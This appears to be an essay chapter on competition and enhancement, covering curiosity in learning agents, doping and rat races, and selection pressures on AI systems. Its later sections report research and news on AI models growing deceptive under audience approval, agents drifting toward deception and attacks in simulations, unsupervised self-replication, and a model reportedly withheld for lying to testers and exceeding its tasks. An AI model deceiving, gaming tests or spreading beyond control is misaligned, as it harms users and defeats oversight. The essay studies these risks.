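Its designers could prepare that mind for the unexpected by training it in thousands of simulations with slightly different limbs, floors and weights. Engineers have trained robot hands this way, so that the real world resembles one more variation. The training serves a similar purpose to the rats' wrestling, but nobody designed it to be fun.

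### Curiosity as a number

Programmers have also found that something like curiosity is useful. A system that learns only from rewards may never find any if the first one comes after hundreds of correct moves. One solution is to pay the system a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. A well-known method from 2018, *random network distillation*, works as follows:

1. Create a neural network with random settings that turns any game screen into a list of numbers, and never change it.
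2. Train a second network to predict those numbers from the screens that the player has seen.
3. On each new screen, measure the second network's error. The error is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar.
4. Add the error, multiplied by a constant, to the points that the game awards.
5. Train the player to earn as much as possible of this total, and repeat.

The method averaged about 8,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are rare, compared with about 4,700 for an average human player. That was a milestone at the time.

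An older method, *novelty search*, ignores the goal completely. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley used it to evolve programs that steered simulated robots through a maze full of dead ends. They kept the robots that ended up farthest from where earlier robots had gone. In their hardest maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while selecting the robots that got closest to the exit succeeded in only three. The robots that came closest were mostly stuck behind a wall, the equivalent of a local peak in the NK model.

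A reward for surprise can also go wrong, because an agent that seeks whatever it can't predict may spend all its time watching static on a television. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* argues that rewards based on surprise don't adequately explain human curiosity. According to *Merits of curiosity* (Gruaz and colleagues, 2024), the most useful form of curiosity depends on the environment and the agent's goal. Agents that redesigned themselves to compete might therefore narrow their curiosity to suit their work. For example, a baker might stay curious about yeast but lose interest in the stars.

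More recent work tries to make such drives more lifelike. Sensorimotor AI's *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a talk by Reece Keller, who considers an agent autonomous if its internal states can motivate it and it can switch between internal and external drives. In 2025 Keller and colleagues built a simulated zebrafish larva with no external rewards. Its drive came from comparing what it was learning about the world with what it had learned in its normal surroundings. When swimming no longer moved it forward, it alternated between struggling and giving up, as real larvae do. Its curiosity was still a number in a program, and the match in behavior doesn't show whether the simulation or a real larva enjoys exploring.

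### Exploring because it pays

Soares argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that people confuse behaving curiously with valuing curiosity for its own sake. A capable agent has to notice when something surprises it and investigate until it understands. But it could do this because it has worked out that knowledge will be useful, just as it could avoid walking in front of a truck without fearing death. Soares accepts that AI systems might have something like curiosity, but rejects the inference that they must.

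*Emergent exploration* gives a simple example. An agent can stay at place A, which pays nothing, or try place B, which is equally likely to pay 1 or −1 at every step. If B is good, the agent stays there for all *L* remaining steps and earns *L*. If B is bad, it loses 1 and goes back to A. Trying B is therefore worth, on average,

0.5 × *L* + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5(*L* − 1)

This is more than zero whenever the agent has more than one step left. An agent that only wants reward will explore B even without a bonus for novelty.

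The example is about AIXI, an ideal planner that no real computer could run. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10<sup>20</sup> sequences to compare. A built-in drive to try new things needs only a quick calculation at each step, so it may be the better design even if it sometimes wastes time. Another reader of Soares's essay raised the related objection that a superintelligent agent might be able to plan its exploration, but it first has to become superintelligent, and curiosity is a very effective way to learn before it knows enough to plan.

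This is a good reply, and it would save part of what people value. An agent with such a drive would seek new things for their own sake, so in Byrnes's terms it would care about them rather than just find them useful. But the drive might be wanting without pleasure, like that of the cocaine users who felt nothing from the drug they were working for.

The drive could also be temporary. The commenter who described the robot cat noted that curiosity is useful only if the world holds surprises, but not so many that nothing learned stays true, and if the learner lives long enough to benefit. Perhaps this is why young animals are more curious than old ones. An AI system can learn from what billions of curious people have already written down. A group of systems could also explore without any curious members if each kept testing a single idea and all learned from the results.

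Agents that copy each other can get the full benefit of curiosity without all being curious. Suppose a million agents at A share everything they learn. One of them tries B, and if B is good, the rest follow a step later. Each of the others then has an even chance of earning 1 per step for *L* − 1 steps, which is worth 0.5(*L* − 1), exactly as much as exploring is worth to the explorer. So even if a built-in drive is the most efficient way to explore, only one agent in the million needs it.

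## What enhancement races in sport, science and work show

People alter their bodies, habits and methods to win races, publish papers and earn promotions, though they can't copy themselves or edit their motives. Their sacrifices, and the reasons others refuse to make them, give some idea of how agents that can redesign themselves more extensively might compete.

### Why both athletes dope

In 1987 Gunnar Breivik described doping as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each competitor's best choice leaves both worse off than they could have been. *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport* (Haugen, 2023) gives a simple version. Suppose two equally good sprinters compete for $1 million. A sprinter who dopes always beats one who doesn't, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Testers catch 10% of dopers, who keep the prize but lose $2 million in other ways,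 so doping has an expected cost of $200,000.

| Your expected earnings | Rival stays clean | Rival dopes |
|---|---|---|
| You stay clean | $500,000 | $0 |
| You dope | $800,000 | $300,000 |

Each sprinter expects $300,000 more by doping, whatever the other does. So both dope and expect $300,000 each, although they would expect $500,000 each if neither did. In general, both dope if the prize is more than twice the expected cost of doping. In this example, testers would have to catch more than a quarter of dopers to make doping unprofitable.

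Testers may have to catch many more dopers when a win is worth far more than an ordinary season. Scientific American's *The Doping Game* (2008) uses invented but plausible sums for cycling: $10 million for winning the Tour de France and $1 million for an ordinary year. If testers catch 10% of dopers and the penalty is $1 million, a rider with clean rivals expects to make $8.9 million by doping. If the rivals dope, a clean rider expects to lose $0.4 million, because the team may drop anyone who can't keep up. (A misprint in the magazine leaves out the minus sign.) Even with a $5 million penalty, testers would have to catch more than 60% of dopers before a rider with clean rivals did better by staying clean.

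With more competitors, the result depends on how the prizes are divided. Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi (2013), in *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, prove that if the prize falls by the same amount from each place to the next, either everyone dopes or nobody does. Among eight equally good finalists, doping moves you from an average place of 4.5 to first if the other seven are clean. If they all dope, it moves you from eighth to an average of 4.5. Either way you gain three and a half places, so your decision doesn't depend on what the others do. A small change in penalties could then switch the whole field from clean to doped.

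If the winner takes everything, some athletes may stay clean. Suppose eight finalists compete for an $800,000 prize and doping has an expected cost of $150,000. If five dope, each can expect $160,000 in prize money, slightly more than the cost. A sixth doper would reduce this to about $133,000, so the other three finalists stay clean.

Haugen points out that training creates the same dilemma as doping. So do better coaches, diets and shoes, though people object to these less. He thinks ordinary markets are different, because when firms compete closely, an investment rarely earns back more than twice its cost. But a bakery that falls behind may lose the whole business rather than one year's profit. Hanson's economy also looks more like sport than baking, since a few clans earn most of the wages.

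### How many athletes dope

Drug tests catch few athletes. At the 2011 World Championships in athletics, 0.5% of tests were positive, according to the University of Tübingen. Athletes are unlikely to admit doping in an ordinary survey, so researchers at the championships used one that hid what each answer meant.

Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If it fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question, whether the birthday was in the first half of the year. Otherwise the question was whether the athlete had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Nobody else could tell which question an athlete had answered. About a third of athletes should get the harmless question, and half of those should say yes. If *d* is the share who doped, then

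share answering yes ≈ (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × *d*)

If 46% say yes, for example, about 44% doped.

*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), by Rolf Ulrich and colleagues, estimates from a survey of 2,167 athletes that 43.6% of those at the 2011 World Championships and 57.1% of those at the Pan-Arab Games later that year had doped. Even after allowing for ways athletes might have misunderstood or ignored the instructions, the researchers put the figures at no less than 30% and 45%.

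Careless answers alone probably don't explain the estimate that 43.6% of athletes had doped. Someone who presses a button at random says yes half the time, which pulls the estimate toward 50%. But if only 20% had doped, about 79% of athletes would have had to answer at random to produce an estimate that high.

A more serious challenge came from a second survey at the same two events. Athletes read four statements about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many of the five were true. In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) used these answers to estimate that 21.2% had doped at the World Championships and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games. Petróczi also worked on the 2018 paper. She and her colleagues warn against assuming that the higher of two estimates is closer to the truth.

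In the second survey, two of the four birthday statements should be true on average, so the average count should be at least two even if nobody dopes. At the World Championships it was about 1.8. Petróczi and colleagues assume that 32% of athletes ignored the instructions and chose low numbers. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) suggests instead that many lost count, because they had to keep the total in their heads. This explanation fits the answers about as well as the first and implies that at least 36.7% doped. Ulrich and colleagues also note that the method behind the lower doping estimates put the use of vitamins and other supplements at 8.6%, while other studies of elite athletes find around 70%.

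Other sports and levels of competition seem to have less doping. In *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026) combined 34 studies with 46,052 participants. They estimate that among competitive athletes in studies covering several sports, 14.1% had doped in the past year and 22.6% at some point. These figures include regional and student athletes, who have less to gain. The estimates are also uncertain because, in the studies that checked, an average of 29% of participants had not followed the instructions.

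Even by the highest estimate, more than half the athletes at the World Championships were clean, although those who doped ran little risk of failing a test. Some clean athletes may have feared for their health or seen no chance of a medal, and others probably thought doping was wrong. Conscience might weaken if athletes came to believe that all their rivals doped. The sports-medicine paper *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement* objects to promotional material for the Enhanced Games, a competition that allows doping, for implying that a large share of athletes already dope in secret.

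### When doping is allowed

The first Enhanced Games took place in Las Vegas in May 2026. Winners could collect $250,000, and *Enhanced Games 2026* (Mata, 2026) reports bonuses of up to $1 million for beating a world record. The organizers say that 91% of the athletes used testosterone, 79% growth hormone, 62% stimulants and 41% EPO, which increases the number of red blood cells (Reason, *The Enhanced Games Proved Enhancement Works But Youth Works Better*, 2026).

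The results were modest. Bangor University (2026) reports one world record in 22 events and says three of the winners stated that they had not taken drugs. One of them, the sprinter Fred Kerley, won the men's 100 meters in 9.97 seconds. He had run 9.81 at the Paris Olympics, where 9.97 would have put him last in the final. However, false starts and an untied shoe interrupted the Las Vegas race four times (Euronews, 2026).

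Kristian Gkolomeev's record may be due more to his suit than to drugs. He swam 50 meters freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the existing record and about 3% faster than his official best from 2018, wearing a type of suit that ordinary competitions ban. Quillette's *The Enhanced Games* (2026) cites research in which such suits made elite swimmers up to 5.5% faster, more than enough to account for his whole improvement. It also reports that the sprinters ran about half a second slower on average than at their peak, and slower than in their most recent season.

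The best evidence that the drugs worked is that 13 athletes set 21 personal bests, on average 6.4 years after their previous ones. Athletes in their thirties usually get slower, so this would be surprising if nothing had helped them. But suits could have helped the swimmers, and large prizes may have made everyone train harder. At least one swimmer who set personal bests, Sohib Khaled, was 22 and had taken no drugs.

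The event was a poor experiment. The athletes took the drugs for nine weeks instead of the planned 20, the organizers did not publish what each one took, and nobody assigned the drugs at random. The results suggest that nine weeks of drugs could not make up for age or for having only 42 athletes to choose from, but they don't show that doping is useless.

The harm to health may take much longer to appear. DW reports that health experts warned some of the drugs could shorten lives, while the organizers replied that American regulators had approved all of them. McGill University cites a Danish study in which steroid users had three times non-users' risk of death. The risk to the athletes in Las Vegas could be lower, because they had medical supervision and the steroid users in the study may have differed from non-users in other ways.

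### Drugs that make people feel cleverer

Some students and researchers take drugs to concentrate better. In an informal online poll by the journal *Nature* in 2008, about one in five of 1,400 respondents said they had taken such drugs without a medical reason. People who use these drugs were probably more likely to respond. A third said they would feel pressure to give the drugs to their own children if other children at school took them.

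The measured benefits are small. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined the results of trials on healthy adults who had slept normally. Modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, improved performance by about 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Methylphenidate, better known as Ritalin, improved it by about 0.21. They found no clear benefit from amphetamine.

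People can feel a benefit that does not show up in tests. Irena Ilieva, Joseph Boland and Martha Farah gave 46 healthy adults an amphetamine medicine on one occasion and a placebo on another. The drug did not improve most of the 13 measures of mental performance, but people thought they had done better when they took it.

Stimulants can also increase effort without improving the result. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues asked 40 people to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack. On modafinil, methylphenidate or amphetamine, people spent longer and tried more combinations than on a placebo, but the items they chose were worth slightly less. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs.

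A competitor who judged a drug by how hard they worked while taking it might keep using one that made their performance worse. An employer who judged it by hours worked could make the same mistake.

### Selection for quick research

Competition can also make scientific work worse without anyone intending it. In *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated 100 laboratories that differ in how much effort they put into each study. More effort means fewer false positives but fewer studies. Only positive results count fully toward a laboratory's success. In each round an old laboratory closes, and a successful one founds a replacement that uses nearly the same methods.

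The table compares simulated laboratories at their starting level of effort and at the lowest possible level. One hypothesis in ten is true, and laboratories at both levels detect 80% of the true ones.

| | Starting effort | Lowest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Studies per round | 0.63 | 1 |
| False hypotheses that test positive | 5% | 67% |
| Positive results per round | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Share of positive results that are wrong | 36% | 88% |

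The careless laboratory has almost nine times as many positive results, so its methods spread until nearly every laboratory makes the least possible effort. Nobody in the model cheats or knows which methods succeed. Smaldino and McElreath also let laboratories repeat one another's studies and penalized those whose results failed to replicate. This slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it.

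Real researchers can see which methods lead to jobs, so they might reach the same point much sooner than they would through blind selection. They can also see the damage and change the rules. Some journals now accept a study for publication before anyone knows its result, which removes much of the reward for false positives.

### Solving problems without understanding them

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed a statement titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics when they race to solve famous ones as benchmarks. They said a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

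The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, had already called for action on the challenges that AI poses for mathematical research. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) explains why he helped write the declaration and says that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. Commercial competition can also encourage secrecy. The mathematician Jim Portegies told Scientific American that technology companies often keep important details private. For example, Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but a journal did not publish the methods until more than a year later.

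There is a good case on the other side. People who need a result can use it whether or not they understand the proof, and mathematicians can study a published proof for as long as they like. Solutions to famous problems are also hard to fake, which makes these problems fairer tests than most benchmarks. Human mathematicians have raced and kept secrets too. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years and told almost nobody.

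But Wiles had to understand a great deal of mathematics to win. As long as nobody could solve a hard problem without such understanding, competition for solutions also rewarded people for acquiring it. If a company can now get a solution without any person first understanding the mathematics, competition no longer rewards understanding in the same way. This is an example of the change Bostrom fears, in which something people value stops being necessary for success. Understanding won't necessarily disappear, since mathematicians still want it and AI could help them get it.

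### Working long hours to prove a point

In 1976 the economist George Akerlof described a *rat race* in which people work harder than they would like to distinguish themselves from less productive colleagues. Suppose a law firm wants partners who don't mind long hours but can't tell which of its lawyers those are. Some would like to work 45 hours a week and others 55. Becoming a partner is worth $400,000 to each of them, and each weekly hour beyond their preferred number is as bad as losing $20,000.

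A lawyer who prefers to work 45 hours a week would work up to 65 to become a partner, because 20 extra hours at $20,000 each come to $400,000. So lawyers who prefer 55 must work slightly more than 65 to distinguish themselves. Those ten or so extra hours a week would be unnecessary if the firm could observe the lawyers' preferences directly.

In a 1996 study, Renée Landers, James Rebitzer and Lowell Taylor looked for such a race in two large American law firms. About two-thirds of the associates they surveyed, the lawyers who hope to become partners, said they would rather work 5% less for the same pay than take a 5% raise for the same hours or work more for a larger raise. The firms also treated long hours as important evidence when they chose partners. Both findings fit Akerlof's model, though tired people might ask for shorter hours in any job, and two firms are a small sample.

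Some employers now put similar pressure on people to use AI. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that using AI was a basic expectation and would count in performance reviews. Teams that wanted more people would first have to show why AI could not do the work. Later that year Meta told employees that what they achieved with AI would count in their 2026 reviews.

Such demands can come before there is good evidence that AI helps. In a randomized trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence of their effect today. But the trial shows that skilled people can misjudge whether a new way of working helps them. If performance reviews count how much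 people use AI, workers will also use it where it doesn't help, much as lawyers stay late to show that they don't mind long hours.

### Restraints that copying would weaken

Useful changes can spread quickly among people without a new generation having to replace the old one. Dick Fosbury won the Olympic high jump in 1968 by going over the bar backward, and 28 of the 40 jumpers at the next Olympics used his technique. It was legal, and anyone could see how it worked. Secret and illegal methods spread too. The drug EPO came onto the market in the late 1980s, and in 1998 customs officers found large supplies of it in a Tour de France team's car.

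But the evidence that people in these races have sacrificed health, free time and the reliability of their work is much clearer than the evidence that they have changed what they care about. An athlete who dopes may love the sport as much as before. The races are therefore good evidence that competitors will give up a lot to win, but only indirect evidence that they would delete their other values.

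Several limits that hold people back would be weaker for minds that can copy themselves. One is not knowing what works. If a sprinter's times vary by about 1% from race to race, confirming a 0.3% gain from a drug takes roughly 180 races with it and 180 without. At 20 races a year, that is 18 years, longer than most careers. Emulations that divided the races among themselves could finish in a day. They could also identify changes that only feel useful, and so might avoid some of the pointless sacrifices that people make.

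Fear of lasting harm would matter less too, because an agent could try a change on a copy and go back to the original if the change went wrong. Even harm that takes decades to appear could be caught this way, since an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through 20 years in about a week. The copy would still suffer the harm, so an agent that cared about its copies might refuse to run the test.

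Conscience may be the restraint on enhancement that would weaken most if agents could be copied. If half of all athletes would never dope, half the places in a race can still go to people who refuse. But copies of a single agent willing to enhance itself could fill every place, even if none of the agents that refuse changed their minds.

Bans on redesign, however, might work better than doping bans do in sport. Drug testers look for traces that disappear from the body within days or weeks, whereas an inspector could compare an agent's code with a registered version and detect any alteration at once. A league of emulations could enforce such a ban this way if every member had to submit to inspection. As with the bakers' agreement to keep their gardens, the league would still need a way to deal with competitors who never joined.

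## What competition now selects for in AI systems

AI systems are the closest existing example of agents redesigned to compete. A developer can copy one, alter it and test the new version against the old one in an afternoon. Some coding agents already rewrite their own programs, but people still decide most of the changes. How competition affects AI systems therefore depends largely on what their makers and buyers reward.

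### The argument that selection favors selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition among companies and armies will produce AI systems that harm people, even if nobody wants this. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, so they can hold for languages, car designs or AI.

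Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behavior that helps a system spread at others' expense, regardless of intent. An AI system that puts people out of work can be selfish in this sense, and so can one that a company depends on too heavily to switch off. He also applies the word to systems that help each other but not humans. This is much broader than the everyday meaning, so AI systems can be "selfish" without being ruthless or scheming.

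Hendrycks expects selfishness mainly because moral limits rule out some profitable actions. Suppose some companies tell their agents never to break the law, and others tell theirs only not to get caught. Agents with the looser instruction can do everything the others can, and can also break the law when they are unlikely to be caught. If this lets them multiply 1% faster per generation, they would need 924 generations to take over, which is 462 years at two new models a year. But Hendrycks imagines AI systems that design their own successors and pass through several generations in minutes. At one generation a minute, the change would take about 15 hours. Companies could also copy the looser instruction.

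Hendrycks doesn't think human control over design solves the problem, because developers are under competitive pressure when they decide what to build. If one developer refuses to build a ruthless agent, another may build it and win the customers.

### Breeding dogs and building AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich point out that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's three conditions. Yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, often by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that selfishness typically comes from *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Hendrycks shows that AI meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but his conclusion depends on selection being blind.

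By one definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI still meets this definition, because companies decide which models to develop and release. Domestication doesn't make AI safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might want AI systems that are good at killing.

Competition among breeders doesn't have to produce selfishness either. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of security failures that came to light after the Lockerbie bombing in 1988. But an unsafe airline endangers its own customers, while an AI system that spreads lies for a political campaign mainly harms people who didn't buy it. Boudry and Friederich also accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and its makers understand it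 less well.

Breeders can select only for traits they can observe. They easily notice when an animal bites, but people selecting AI systems may not notice a false answer. Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI system might hide its selfish aims to avoid elimination, and reply that it would have to be selfish already. That is a fair reply about deliberate scheming, but a system could become misleading without any aims to hide if people reward answers that only seem right.

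The situation would change if AI systems "went feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous. They doubt that highly capable systems would leave their own evolution to blind selection, since such systems could plan it instead. But planning would not protect values that don't help a system compete if the systems doing the planning mainly wanted to win.

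### Which conditions hold now

AI already meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because models differ, their successors inherit methods and data, and developers keep some model lines and abandon others. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each trained model as an organism and counts fine-tuning and the training of successors as reproduction.

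AI systems can also be counted by computing power. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), an individual is the amount needed to run one copy of a standard model. Revenue and attention lead to more copies, so a popular model "reproduces" whenever its owner buys more chips to run it.

AI does not yet normally spread by reproducing without human control, but some researchers are worried enough about this to address AI systems directly. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) ends by asking any model that reads it not to make itself evolve. It warns that evolving replicators become a species of their own, compete for resources, and gradually lose traits that selection does not favor.

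The dispute continued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned about AI that can evolve, and Boudry replied that AI was still domesticated. Experiments can help by showing what particular kinds of competition reward.

### Training models to please an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for approval makes language models less honest. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and each of 20 simulated people with different life stories commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them chose. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the comments.

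The table shows that variant's results on about 1,000 new items per task. Another language model judged which messages were deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its original version | Deceptive messages per 1,000 before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 9 | 13 |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 23 | 26 |
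| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 57 | 72 |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 51 | 64 |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 17 | 48 |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 78 | 55 |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

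The size of the effect varies a great deal. Qwen's deceptive social media posts almost tripled, but Llama's fell by more than a quarter. In sales, misrepresentation rose by three or four messages per 1,000, which could easily be chance. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% also means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests instead of half, not that sales rose by 6.3%. With a second simulated audience, described only by facts such as age and income, misrepresentation in sales still rose on average, but disinformation in elections did not.

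Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, but they saw only the descriptions. A customer who receives a watch case that isn't silicone may return it and warn others, and the experiment didn't allow for this. The results therefore show what competition can reward when the audience never discovers a lie. OpenAI's training service rejected El and Zou's election material, but they knew of no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

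### When rivals' biases cancel out

Competition can also protect users from AI systems that all have the wrong aims. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* for cases where some weighted average of the systems' aims, plus or minus a constant, is close to what the user wants.

In one example, a doctor consults models that belong to drug companies. Each model's goals include both the patient's recovery and the sale of its owner's drug. Suppose there are two drugs, and each company values a sale as much as three points of benefit to the patient.

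| Drug | Benefit to the patient | Value to A's maker | Value to B's maker | Average of the two makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 11 | 9.5 |

The model from A's maker favors A, the worse drug. But the average is 1.5 points above the patient's benefit for both drugs, so the biases cancel. If the doctor were about to prescribe A, B's maker would gain by having its model explain why B is better. More generally, any outcome that falls short of the doctor's best is also worse for at least one company. That company can gain by making its model more informative, provided that one model can convey what the doctor needs to know.

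Once no company can gain by changing its model, the doctor does about as well as they would with a perfectly aligned model. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for a doctor who evaluates every model and then uses only the best.

Now suppose rest without any drug would be worth 9 points to the patient. Neither company earns anything from rest, so its average value stays at 9, below drug B's 9.5. The biases don't cancel, because both companies want to sell a drug. Competition among AI companies might fail in the same way if they all gained from keeping users online longer.

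Collina and colleagues also found that, in survey data, a suitable weighted average of many language models matched people's answers better than any single model did. This supports the assumption for opinions on which models differ, but not for interests that all the models' makers share. The proof also requires users to know how each model behaves, and El and Zou's audiences didn't know this.

Even where the result holds, it protects the user rather than any values the AI systems have. Millidge hopes that competition will give such systems cooperative values, but the drug companies' models only have to give good advice, which they could do without caring about patients.

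### Populations of agents under selection

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, created two small markets with selection and blind variation. Twenty agents solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All ran the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit.

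When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose instructions were reworded from those of a more profitable agent. Neither the agents nor the model that did the rewording had information about how the market paid. After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the market that punished errors and fallen from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens.

Nobody had selected against accuracy in this market, but agents that skipped their working survived longer and were not penalized for mistakes. An agent that used 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. In eight of ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder. Some of the surviving instructions included the statement "silence is mandatory".

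The researchers also ran a version without payments, replacing two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though with only ten runs this could be chance. If anything, rewording made the agents more careful, and charging for tokens overcame that tendency. This resembles a business removing a rose garden that costs money and attracts no customers. A buyer who checked the answers would have made accuracy profitable again.

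*Evolving Deception* (2026) comes closer to self-redesign, because its agents revised their own strategies as they competed for contracts. In tests with six language models and 50 scenarios, the agents drifted toward deception, even where honest strategies were viable. The paper attributes this to deceptive strategies carrying over better from one task to another. An agent can exaggerate its abilities in almost any bid, whereas an honest bid has to fit the particular job.

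In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Willis, Zhao and colleagues simulated 512 users, each of whom chose one of three language models and told it to act either selfishly or for the good of the group. Users tended to copy the choices of others who earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of imitation. Welfare ranges from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

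| Game | Groups of 4: users choosing the common good | Welfare | Groups of 64: users choosing the common good | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a shared benefit | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the shared-benefit game, each contribution is doubled and split equally among the group. A player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who do so well that others copy them.

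The players could not talk, recognize one another or build a reputation, so the simulation leaves out much of what Millidge thinks makes cooperation advantageous. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast, and suggest adding reputations and communication to the simulation.

Agents' behavior also depends on what they compete for. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9% to 14% of actions when agents competed to survive at moderate pressure. Attacks disappeared when every agent survived and they competed for mates instead. The paper attributes this behavior to what the language model had already learned from human writing. The choice of model can matter for the same reason. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which cooperation increased over ten generations among agents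 running Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those running GPT-4o.

### A company that held back

Developers can also reject a model before customers can choose it. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and observers expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

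This is domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense. The model had an ability that customers would pay for, and its maker still refused to let it spread. The decision is hard for Hendrycks to explain if competition always rewards the most capable agent, but it fits a market where buyers also care about trust. A company that gives an agent access to its accounts has good reason to avoid one that lies or exceeds its instructions.

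But holding back may not have hurt OpenAI much. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company with no other good model to sell might have decided differently. Tests also select only against the faults they reveal, and a model that recognizes a test may pass it without being honest.

Buyers, rules and reputation affect whether a company releases a possibly unsafe model. Suppose that releasing it would earn the company $1 billion, and that a serious incident would cost $10 billion in lost customers and damage to its reputation. A company that cares only about profit will hold the model back if the chance of an incident is above 10%. If the law also made it pay $30 billion for harm to other people, it would hold the model back at any chance above 2.5%. Competition could therefore select for the same model under one set of rules and against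 it under another, as long as someone could detect the harm and trace it to the company.
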